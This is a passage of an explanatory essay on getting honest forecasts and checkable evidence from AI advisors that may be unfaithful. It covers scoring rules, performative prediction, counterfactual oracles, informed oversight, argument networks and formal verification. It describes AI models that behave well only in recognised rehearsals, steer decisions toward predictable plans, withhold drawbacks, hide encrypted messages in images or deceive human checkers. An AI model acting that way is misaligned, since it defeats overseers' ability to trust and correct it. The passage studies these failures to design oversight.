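One remedy is to limit how much depends on any single piece of advice. The manager in the earlier example is 90% sure of the advisor and faces a gain of $1 million or a loss of $12 million. Switching every customer at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12, a loss of $0.3 million. If the manager instead moves customers in ten equal batches and stops at the first failure, an unfaithful advisor can spoil only one batch, which costs $1.2 million. Even if it spoils the first batch, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1.2, a gain of $0.78 million.

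This works only if a failure shows up before the next batch moves and stays within its own batch. A fault that silently corrupts records until the end of the year would affect all ten batches, and the manager would again face an expected loss. Some decisions also can't be split into batches, such as whether to shut down the old system for good.

The effect of raising the stakes gradually depends on the speed. Suppose that in every decision, good advice gains the company 1 unit for every 12 that bad advice would lose it, and that an enemy advisor gains whatever the company loses. By waiting one more round, the enemy gives up the 1 unit that its good advice gives the company, but it can then do more damage. Waiting benefits the enemy if the stakes grow by more than 1/12, or about 8%, per round. A manager who doubles the stakes after every success therefore gives an enemy a reason to behave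 well until the end. Keeping growth below 8% gives it a reason to offer bad advice at the start, when the damage is smallest, but going from a tenth of the full stakes to all of them would then take at least 29 increases.

A steep rise in stakes can still be useful because it gives a biased party a valuable future to protect by behaving well now. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a game in which the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias. When the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The larger the conflict, the smaller the start and the faster the growth. Reputation can restrain advisors too. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders protected their credibility by passing up potentially profitable chances to advise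 investment. But the restraint lasts only while there is more to gain later, so a steep schedule leaves the most dangerous decisions until last, when this restraint is weakest. The manager also may not control the schedule, since the old billing system could fail next week and force a large decision early.

The manager could also consult advisors with different interests, such as one from the vendor and one from a rival, but competition doesn't guarantee honesty. In Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, competition without reputation increased risky lies and never protected investment.

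### Why a trained model is not quite like a spy

The comparison with spies leaves out several advantages that overseers have over a model. Developers can copy a model and put it through a hundred rehearsals of a future crisis to see when it lies, much as Arghal and colleagues did with their 100 combinations. An intelligence service can't do this with a spy. If an unfaithful model gave bad advice in 5% of realistic, high-stakes rehearsals, a hundred independent rehearsals would have a 99.4% chance of exposing it. Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

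The weak point is that the rehearsals must be realistic. A model that can recognise a rehearsal can behave well in all of them, which puts the manager back in the bottom row of the table, with trust stuck at 0.90. A billing migration is fairly easy to rehearse convincingly because companies have plenty of real code and logs, but a decision with no precedent is much harder to fake.

Erasing the model's memory between conversations doesn't solve the problem either. Unlike a spy, a model wouldn't have to remember a plan, because it could follow a rule such as "help when little is at stake and mislead when a lot is" using only the current request.

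An advisor that can be copied also poses a danger that a single spy doesn't. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, a mathematical model of double agents, finds that a double agent's position always collapses eventually, partly because the risk of exposure builds up over time. But if a thousand companies rely on copies of one advisor, all the copies could give bad advice on the same day, before any company could warn the others.

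Overseers can retrain a model they catch giving bad advice, an option they don't have with an exposed spy. But if developers penalise only the bad advice they catch in rehearsals, the model may learn to tell rehearsals from real decisions instead of learning to be faithful.

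## Scoring forecasts that decide which plan is chosen

When an advisor's forecasts decide which plan the company tries, rewarding the advisor for accuracy can be enough to make it mislead its overseer, even if it has no hidden loyalty.

Suppose the billing manager wants every bill to go out on time next year and has two plans. Plan A, moving to the new system, would succeed with probability 0.60. Plan B, patching the old one, would succeed with probability 0.05. The advisor knows both probabilities. The manager asks the advisor for a forecast for each plan, adopts the plan with the higher forecast, and computes the Brier score of that forecast at the end of the year. Nobody can score the other forecast because the company never tried that plan.

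If the advisor is honest, the manager adopts plan A, and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 0 for A and 0.05 for B, the manager adopts B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The lie about plan A adds nothing to the advisor's loss, because the forecast for a rejected plan is never scored, but it cuts the company's chance of success from 60% to 5%.

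Over 100 such decisions, about five of the adopted plans would succeed, as the advisor forecast, so its record would look excellent. The manager might conclude that the advisor is accurate and that the company is unlucky in its options.

### Why a different accuracy score doesn't help

If a plan has probability *p* of success, an honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. An honest forecast therefore scores as well for a plan that is sure to fail as for one that is sure to work. Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that other symmetric scoring rules, meaning those whose scores stay the same when the labels "success" and "failure" are swapped, have the same problem. As Hudson states their result in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), no symmetric rule for a single advisor can ensure honesty about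 the adopted plan if the manager always adopts the plan with the best forecast.

When there are two possible outcomes, the expected score of an honest forecast under any strictly proper rule is a U-shaped function of the probability. If the rule is also symmetric, the expected score is lowest at 50%, so the advisor would rather be scored on a plan with a 5% chance of success than on one with a 60% chance.

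No rule, asymmetric or not, can give the advisor a positive reason to be honest about every plan if the forecasts fully determine the choice. If the advisor reported 0.30 for plan B instead of 0.05, the manager would still adopt A and the score would be the same. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call a rule *quasi-strictly proper* if it makes honesty about the adopted plan strictly best and gives the advisor no reason to lie about the others.

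Othman and Sandholm found a rule that does this. It gives a score of 2*p* − *p*² if the adopted plan succeeds and −*p*² if it fails, which equals a one-point bonus for success minus the Brier loss. An honest advisor's expected score is *p*², or 0.36 for plan A and 0.0025 for plan B, so the advisor has an incentive to get A adopted. The rule works because someone has specified which outcome is good.

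### Giving the advisor a stake in the plan

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, extend this idea to plans with many possible outcomes. Their advisor recommends a plan and forecasts its results, and the manager follows the recommendation. Let *y* be the value of the outcome to the manager and *m* the advisor's forecast of that value. If the forecast values are positive, the simplest rule that rewards both a good recommendation and an honest forecast is

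$$\text{score} = m\,y - \tfrac12 m^2.$$

The advisor is in effect buying shares in the plan. A forecast of *m* buys *m* shares, each paying *y*, for a total price of *m*²/2. The price per share rises as the advisor buys more, so it maximizes its expected profit by buying until the price reaches what it expects a share to pay. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, it would buy 0.6 shares in plan A and expect a profit of 0.18, compared with about 0.001 for plan B.

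Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper rule in this setting amounts to giving or selling the advisor such shares. The expected value of the recommended plan's results is therefore the only fact about them that the rule can strictly reward the advisor for reporting. Suppose the advisor believes there is a 10% chance of losing the billing records. It could report 1% instead, adjust its other figures to keep the expected value the same, and lose nothing. The score gives the advisor no reason to report that risk accurately, even if the manager needs to know it.

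The manager also has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. An advisor with shares in the measured result gains if the plan goes well, but also if the measurement is too favourable. If there are several advisors, the company should also ban short-selling, since an advisor that profits when the plan goes badly has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

Some advisors already have a stake before anyone scores them. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a weather forecaster related to the owner of a banquet hall, who is advising a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors. The remedy is to subtract the advisor's private benefit from its score:

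$$C(p, x) = S(p, x) - b(d, x).$$

Here *S* is any proper score for forecast *p* when the outcome is *x*, and *b* is what the advisor gains from the decision *d* that its forecast leads to. Subtracting *b* cancels this gain, so only the proper score affects what the advisor reports.

Suppose the manager will switch systems if the vendor's advisor forecasts at least a 50% chance that the number of customers will outgrow the old one, and a switch is worth 0.10 Brier points to the advisor. The advisor believes the chance is 40%. Saying 50% would worsen its expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.25, but it would gain 0.10 from the switch. If the manager penalizes the advisor 0.10 points whenever the company switches, the advisor would no longer gain by exaggerating.

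The manager has to know the size of the benefit. Boutilier shows that if the manager can place each benefit within a range of width δ, the advisor can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. But the Brier score penalizes small lies only lightly, so if δ is 0.01, a gain of 0.02 could offset the penalty for moving the forecast by √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The damage is still limited, because a lie has to change the decision to be worth telling, which is easiest near the threshold, where the manager is almost indifferent.

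The deduction may also discourage the advisor from taking part. To ensure that it takes part, whatever it expects to happen without its forecast, the manager may have to offer compensation as large as the biggest difference that any decision makes to the advisor. This is affordable only if the advisor has much less at stake than the company.

For an AI, the known part of *b* might be a bonus that developers gave it in training for plans that managers approve. The developers could look up the size of that bonus and subtract it, but they have no record of the size of an interest that training produced by accident. Boutilier also assumes that the outcome becomes known whichever decision the manager takes. That is true of customer numbers but not of plans A and B, so the deduction doesn't solve the original problem.

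### Choosing at random

Another way round the impossibility result is for the manager to leave some of the choice to chance. In a simple case of the method that Chen and Kash analyse, the manager divides the Brier loss by the probability of adopting the plan that was tried:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{(r_i - y)^2}{D_i},$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast for the adopted plan, *y* is 1 or 0, and *D<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the manager would adopt that plan after hearing the forecasts. Suppose the manager adopts the favourite nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. The score on the less-favoured plan counts ten times as much, which exactly makes up for its rarity. The advisor's expected loss is then the sum of its Brier losses on both plans, whichever plan is the favourite. Honesty gives 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Reporting 0 for plan A raises the total to 0.60 + 0.0475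 = 0.6475.

Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper rule exists whenever every plan always has some chance of being chosen, and they describe all such rules. The advisor then has a reason to be honest about every plan, and the rule can be written without specifying which outcomes are good. In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), artificial agents scored with strictly proper decision rules learned to solve a repeated choice problem from information spread among them.

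The drawback is that the company must sometimes adopt plan B. If it does so one time in ten, its overall chance of success falls from 60% to 54.5%. Cutting the probability to one in a thousand avoids nearly all of that loss, but then the company will try the less-favoured plan only about once in a thousand decisions, and the penalty on that occasion will be a thousand times the usual size. As Hudson points out, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad plan just because a lottery picked it. If the advisor expects the manager to ignore the lottery when it picks a bad plan, it again has an incentive to lie about plan A.

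When several advisors share the forecasting, choosing the plan at random isn't enough to keep them honest. In a *decision market*, traders take turns revising a shared set of forecasts, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous trader. Chen and Kash describe a market that chooses between two plans with probabilities proportional to their forecasts, using a scoring rule that is strictly proper for one advisor. If the forecasts are 0.80 and 0.70, and the next trader knows that both are correct, the most profitable move is to change both to 0.75, which hides from the company which plan is better. Dividing each trader's payment by the probability of choosing the adopted plan removes this incentive, but the company must still sometimes adopt a bad plan, and the scores are still noisy.

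### Setting two advisors against each other

Hudson's method needs neither lotteries nor a list of values. Two advisors forecast the results of every plan, and each receives its own score on the adopted plan minus the other's:

$$S_1 = s(p_{1,a}, o) - s(p_{2,a}, o).$$

Here *s* is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score, *a* is the adopted plan and *o* is the outcome. An easily predicted plan raises both advisors' scores equally, so neither gains by steering the company towards it. For each plan, the manager looks only at the more hopeful of the two forecasts, then adopts the plan that looks best. If both advisors report 0.05 for plan B, their forecasts for plan A have these results:

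| Advisor 1 on plan A | Advisor 2 on plan A | Plan adopted | Advisor 1's expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | A | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | A | −0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | A | +0.36 |

If both advisors lie about plan A, either can gain 0.36 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. Overstating plan B doesn't help an advisor either. If it reported 0.90 for B, the company would adopt B, and the advisor would expect to lose 0.72 to an honest rival.

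Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager adopts the best plan and both advisors are honest about it, and that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum. The advisors still have no strict reason to be honest about the plans that the manager rejects. A manager who wants good forecasts for some of the rejected plans can randomise among acceptable plans, without risking a disastrous one.

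The proofs assume that the advisors know the same true probabilities, and the method can fail if they don't. Suppose advisor 2 wrongly believes that plan A has a 45% chance and plan B a 50% chance, while advisor 1 knows the true figures. If both report what they believe, the manager adopts A, and advisor 1 expects a lead of 0.15² = 0.0225. If advisor 1 instead lowers its forecast for A to 0.45, the manager adopts B because of advisor 2's mistake. Advisor 1 then expects a lead of 0.45² = 0.2025, so it gains by letting advisor 2 lead the company into a bad plan.

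Two copies of one model would come closer to sharing beliefs, but if each copy reasons that the other will answer exactly as it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports. The competition then gives it no reason to be honest. Training can avoid this by treating the rival's answer as fixed while adjusting the model, as Hudson did.

Hudson's experiments used a small artificial world with eight plans, eight outcomes and a simulated user with random preferences. The training signal deliberately included each forecast's effect on the user's choice. Ordinary training produced a model that predicted the chosen plan's outcome very well, because it steered the user towards predictable plans. Its accuracy across all plans rose at first and then fell, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kept rising. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly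 different predictions from one model removed steering the model had already learned, and did so faster and more fully than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the choice. Hudson proposes studying more complex environments and advisors with different information next.

### Forecasts that change the event

So far, the forecasts have affected outcomes only through the manager's choice of plan. A *self-affecting* forecast (researchers usually say "performative") changes the chance of the event it describes. Suppose the advisor publishes a probability *p* that the vendor of the old billing system will end support for it this year. Customers who hear a high figure leave, and the vendor then has less reason to continue. Let the true chance after the announcement be

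$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

Only one forecast matches the chance it produces, *p* = 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Its expected Brier loss is 0.22. If the advisor announces 1, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected loss falls to 0.10, the lowest possible. Even announcing 0 scores better than the self-consistent forecast, with an expected loss of 0.20. A score-maximising advisor would therefore announce 1 while believing the chance is 0.9, and would make the loss of support considerably more likely by doing so.

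*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast isn't the one that scores best. This mismatch is typical. If the relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

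The error shrinks as the advisor's influence shrinks. For a yes-or-no event scored by the Brier rule, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most the influence (0.7 in the example) times the report's distance from 50%. If the influence were only 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast were still 0.67, the advisor would score best by reporting 0.72 when the true chance would be 0.68, an error many managers could accept.

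For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the overseer likes, and the proof uses exponential scores. In the vendor example, such a score could bring the best-scoring report down to 0.70 when the true chance is 0.69, but it would have to penalise a small misreport near 67% over 100,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven penalties, and they warn that an AI trained on one might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

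Penalties for dishonesty reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who is more likely to catch larger misreports. If the chance of detection is the square of the misreport's size, then in the vendor example a penalty equal to the worst possible Brier score lowers the advisor's best report from 1 to 0.86, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to 0.68. No finite penalty lowers it to the honest 0.67, because for very small exaggerations the gain is proportional to the exaggeration, while the risk of detection is proportional to its square.

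Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, since only the audit can change its reward. But to recognise a misreport, the auditor has to know roughly what the right forecast was. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

Another approach changes how the advisor learns. Oesterheld and colleagues consider training that adjusts each forecast to fit the chance that the previous one produced, without rewarding the advisor for the new forecast's effect on that chance. Starting from 0.50, the vendor forecast would move to 0.55, then to 0.585, and settle at 0.67. The method aims only for accuracy, so the advisor has no incentive to make the event more or less likely.

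Different forecasts can each be accurate and still lead to different futures. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-consistent. Repeated adjustment would end at 10% if it started just below 60%, and at 90% if it started just above. The 10% and 90% forecasts would both be honest, but depositors would much prefer 10%.

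### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the influence altogether. Their *counterfactual oracle* writes an answer, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the system erases the answer unread, waits for the event and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

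$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper score, and *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its best answer is its expectation of *F* in a world where the answer stays hidden.

The drawback is that the answer predicts what happens if nobody reads it, so it can be wrong once people do. Suppose the vendor has a 20% chance of ending support if nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle answers 0.20, the company publishes it, and the true chance rises to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing an accurate forecast raised the company's profit by 30%. The network's error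 fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

This drawback is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. An oracle provides such a prediction when it describes the disaster that would follow if nobody heard the warning.

The oracle also learns slowly. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the company must ask 10,000 questions to get 100 scored examples, and it must do without answers to those 100. It can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only inside the model the AI uses for planning. The company then keeps all the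 real answers, but the result depends on how well the model describes a world without them.

Choosing between plans A and B remains a problem because the automatic scorer can judge a forecast for plan A only if the company tries plan A after an erasure. So the company again has to try plans that it might not have chosen. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments, which somebody must test when the answer is erased.

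Their paper also describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only pick from a short list of safe answers and suits some of these choices. A funder choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's pick and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its pick did. The billing company could do this with small pilot projects, but not with a switch that affects every customer at once. Because people always read this oracle's answer, they should ask it only questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which one is best.

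### Whether a predictor would come to steer

Most of these results describe an advisor that chooses the report with the best expected score. They include Othman and Sandholm's theorem, all four remedies for the choice of plan, and what Oesterheld and colleagues and Chan prove about the best-scoring reports. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would give any answer that led to its release. An AI trained to forecast might not behave like this at all.

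Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* discusses two worries from the story. The first is that people act on the system's predictions, so if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. The second is that a system that benefits from being right might steer events toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

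One reply is that a predictor may not know that it is the one making the predictions. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, discusses a system that might have a "Predict-O-Matic" in its model of the world without treating it as itself. But *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that such a system could still make self-fulfilling forecasts. The system may have noticed that the Predict-O-Matic's forecasts always come true. If it works out that forecasting X would lead to Y, it will reject X and consider Y, continuing until it finds a forecast that would come true once announced.

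Learning from live results can also make a system's predictions drift, even if the system doesn't reason about their effects. Suppose a system predicts one of two outcomes each day. When it predicts "calm", calm always follows, but when it predicts "trouble", trouble follows 99% of the time and calm the other 1%. If the system predicts each outcome about as often as it has recently occurred, calm will be slightly more common in each period than in the one before. A system that started at 50% would predict calm 90% of the time after about 160 periods, and would eventually predict nothing else. If predictions of trouble always came true and predictions of calm came true 99% of the time, the system would drift towards trouble at the same rate.

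Hudson lists several ways steering could arise even if developers never reward a forecast for its effects. A model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. It might learn from historical data, where its forecasts changed nothing, and then behave differently once it detected that its forecasts could affect outcomes. Developers or the market might also select for steering by keeping whichever systems score best.

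Two advisors might forecast the results of plans A and B without ever thinking about their scores. The first forecasts both plans correctly. The second has a harmless-looking habit of underrating new systems, so its client adopts plan B, which fails as the advisor predicted. After a few dozen decisions like this one, the first advisor has an average Brier loss of about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. A manager who renews the contract of the advisor with the better score will unintentionally keep the one whose clients nearly always fail.

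## Giving the overseer evidence that can be checked

If a forecast will take a year to score, a manager may prefer evidence that someone can check today. Such evidence is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose the advisor says the old billing system crashes on any invoice with more than 999 lines. The advisor may have read two million lines of code to find that fault, but an engineer can confirm it in minutes by running such an invoice through a test copy of the system.

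Now suppose the advisor says that no invoice can crash the new system. The engineer could try invoices all week without confirming this, because even a long run of successes can't rule out a fault, though a single crash would show that one exists. This is a problem because the manager mostly wants to know that the plan has no serious fault.

### Informed oversight

The same difficulty affects training when an advisor's rewards depend on an overseer's verdicts. An overseer who can't tell good advice from advice that only looks good will reward both equally. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has written about this as the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which the rewards would work. Write *U*(*y*) for the true value of an output *y* and *B*(*y*) for the overseer's reward. Roughly, the condition is that for every output the advisor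 could produce,

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)],$$

where 𝔼<sub>*A*</sub> is the expected value given everything the advisor knows. The advisor must not be able to find an output that it expects the overseer to overrate.

This can fail even if the overseer is more intelligent than the advisor, because the advisor may have worked something out that the overseer never thought about. Arbital's example is a partly completed Sudoku. In a small version, the advisor places four digits in an empty 4 × 4 grid. Someone must then be able to complete the grid with the digits 1 to 4 appearing once in every row, column and 2 × 2 corner box. Here are a good answer and a bad one:

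| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 2 · · | 1 2 · · |
| Row 2 | · · · · | · · · · |
| Row 3 | · · 1 · | · · 3 · |
| Row 4 | · · 4 · | · · 4 · |

Neither answer repeats a digit where it shouldn't. But in the bad answer, no digit fits in the third cell of the top row, because 1 and 2 are already in its row and 3 and 4 are in its column. The overseer can spot this dead end on a grid this small, but finding one on a very large grid could take a long search.

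Being good at Sudoku doesn't help the overseer much. There are 288 ways to fill the empty grid, and only three of them contain the good answer's four digits. An overseer who solves the puzzle independently will probably get a different grid, which doesn't show whether the advisor's answer works. Similarly, each step in the first month of a migration plan may look sensible and still leave no way to finish by the end of the year.

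The overseer can fix this by asking for the completed grid and checking its four rows, four columns and four boxes. An advisor that did the work can supply the grid with no extra effort.

Other cases have no such remedy. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that draws pictures of cats and might hide encrypted messages in the least significant bits of the image. Those bits are random in an innocent picture, and a well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the recipient's private key, so an overseer can't tell the pictures apart, however intelligent it is. A comment on Arbital's page points out that the Sudoku solver can justify a good answer, but for the picture there may be a short proof that it is bad and none that it is good.

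Taylor and colleagues also consider an AI that writes novels and might plagiarise. Copying and rewording a novel is easier than detecting the copy, so even an overseer who reads much better than the AI could miss it. Christiano suggested training the AI to produce a report along with each output, which in this case would list the works the novel draws on. But a list of sources won't reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody thought of. Taylor and colleagues don't know what form of report would be open-ended enough to reveal such misconduct, or how to train an AI to give an informative report when the report lowers the score of the AI's own work.

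### Rewarding explanations

One way to get such reports is to add a reward for informativeness to the reward for approval. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the two rewards can conflict. Suppose the billing advisor can recommend a fast migration with a hidden drawback or a slow one without. The manager scores each recommendation for approval and for how much the explanation revealed:

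| Recommendation | Approval | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan, drawback withheld | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fast plan, drawback explained | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Slow plan, explained | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose an advisor must recommend to a manager either a slow plan or a fast plan that has a drawback. The advisor does best by recommending the fast plan and keeping quiet about the drawback. If the manager could force it to explain, it would recommend the slow plan, even if the fast one was better and the drawback was minor but the manager would overreact to it, so the advisor would learn to avoid good plans that are awkward to explain.

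Saunders proposes that the overseer score each plan before reading its explanation, using what earlier explanations have taught, and reward an explanation only for new information. The first time the advisor recommends the fast plan and explains the drawback, it scores 9 for the plan and 3 for the explanation. The next time, the manager already knows about the drawback, so the same recommendation scores 4 for the plan and 0 for the explanation. The advisor no longer loses by disclosing the drawback, because training treats each recommendation as a separate episode, which gives it no reason to protect its later scores.

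Saunders notes that training would be harder, since the advisor is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. There may also be a period when the advisor can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well. And the method doesn't help with deceptions that no explanation would teach the overseer to recognise in future.

The scheme also rewards the advisor for having flaws to disclose. The comment on Arbital's page warns that if an AI is rewarded for information and also chooses the action, it will choose actions that give it a lot to report. In the example, a bad plan with a new flaw earns 12, while a sound plan with nothing to disclose earns at most 10 on a ten-point scale. The company should therefore use this scheme only in training, on plans nobody will carry out.

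### Argument networks

A manager who can't follow a whole argument might be able to check one step of it. Tor Økland Barstad develops this idea in a series of posts that opens with *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022). Barstad first observes that a proof of a mathematical conjecture is much harder to fake than most things people might request from an AI, then asks how far other arguments could share that property.

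In an *argument network*, each node contains either an assumption or a single step of reasoning, and the conclusions of some nodes serve as assumptions for others. Each node has to make sense on its own. Barstad would also restrict steps to a short list of templates, such as "this is an A; every A is a B; therefore this is a B", because an AI that can choose its wording freely has more ways to mislead.

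Barstad expects a careful review of one node might take 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 nodes would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. So other AI systems would predict how reviewers would answer, and people would check a sample of those predictions. A scoring function combines the predicted answers with features of the network, such as how many assumptions it needs and how long its chains of reasoning are. The function can give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool.

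The most original part is the test of the scoring function. The AI has to build the best network it can for a claim, then the best one for the opposite claim. If both score highly, the scoring function has what Barstad calls *wiggle room*, and a high score is not a reason to believe the claim. Other AIs search for scoring functions with less wiggle room. They have to choose from a restricted set, since otherwise they could submit a function that gives high scores to the conclusions they prefer.

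Steps that reviewers rightly find acceptable can still lead to a false conclusion. For example, an AI advisor might argue that if the new system can finish the monthly billing on time for *n* customers, it can do so for *n* + 1. Starting from a successful test with 1,000 customers, 999,000 such steps lead to the conclusion that the system can handle a million. If its limit is 400,000, exactly one of the steps is false, so a reviewer who was 99.9999% sure of each step would be well calibrated. From these estimates, a scoring function that treated the steps as independent would give the conclusion a probability of about 37%, although it is false.

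The wiggle-room test would catch this trick. The system can't handle a billion customers, and one could argue that if it can't handle *n* + 1, it surely can't handle *n*. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that it can't handle a million. The same kind of step supports both claims, so a good scoring function would have to forbid it or penalise it heavily.

But the test can't catch a mistake that all the reviewers share because, like the consistency checks on long-range forecasts, it compares arguments only with one another. Suppose the reviewers all believe that the vendor ran its load test on realistic invoices, when it actually used very short ones. The AI could then build a convincing network for the false claim and none for the true one, so the false claim would pass the test.

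It also works only if the AI tries equally hard to argue both sides. An AI that wanted people to trust a flawed scoring function could argue badly for the claims it wanted them to reject. Barstad states this assumption but leaves open how to guarantee it. Barstad also says that low wiggle room may be achievable only in fields with little ambiguity, such as mathematics and computer science.

### From trained verifiers to proof checkers

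*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained models to give answers a weaker model could check. The experiment used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

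Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human verdicts. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training had also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

The method needs an answer key during training, and most of the billing manager's questions don't have one. A trained verifier can also make mistakes that a stronger prover could find. The large projects of 2026 in mathematics and software avoid this second problem by using a fixed program as the verifier. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, has a small core called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that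 it then doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

Finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude spent 11 days writing a version in Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A human reviewer who wrongly accepted one line in a million would miss about 13 errors. A computer running Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can apply the same rules to every line.

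### What the proofs about 123 libraries establish

Proofs can also address the engineer's hard question of whether any input can crash the new system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude had to prove that no input, up to a set size, could make these tests fail.

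EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a theorem for each of 239 test programs, stating that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The theorems apply to programs running one thread at a time, with a fixed memory budget, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude patched some bugs along the way, so some of the theorems are about corrected code. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts at 180 million lines.

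Testing could never establish this, because even if inputs were only eight bytes long, a computer trying a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all.

The theorems also don't show that the libraries are free of bugs. They don't cover other ways of calling the library or several threads running at once. A billing library that charged every customer twice could satisfy such a theorem, as long as it never crashed. Proving that a program gives the right results requires a precise description of the right results. Researchers did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, but the work took years.

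The billing company's servers probably don't use RISC-V processors either. Most servers use the x86 design, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 and is believed to be the first of its kind.

### What the proof checker can't check

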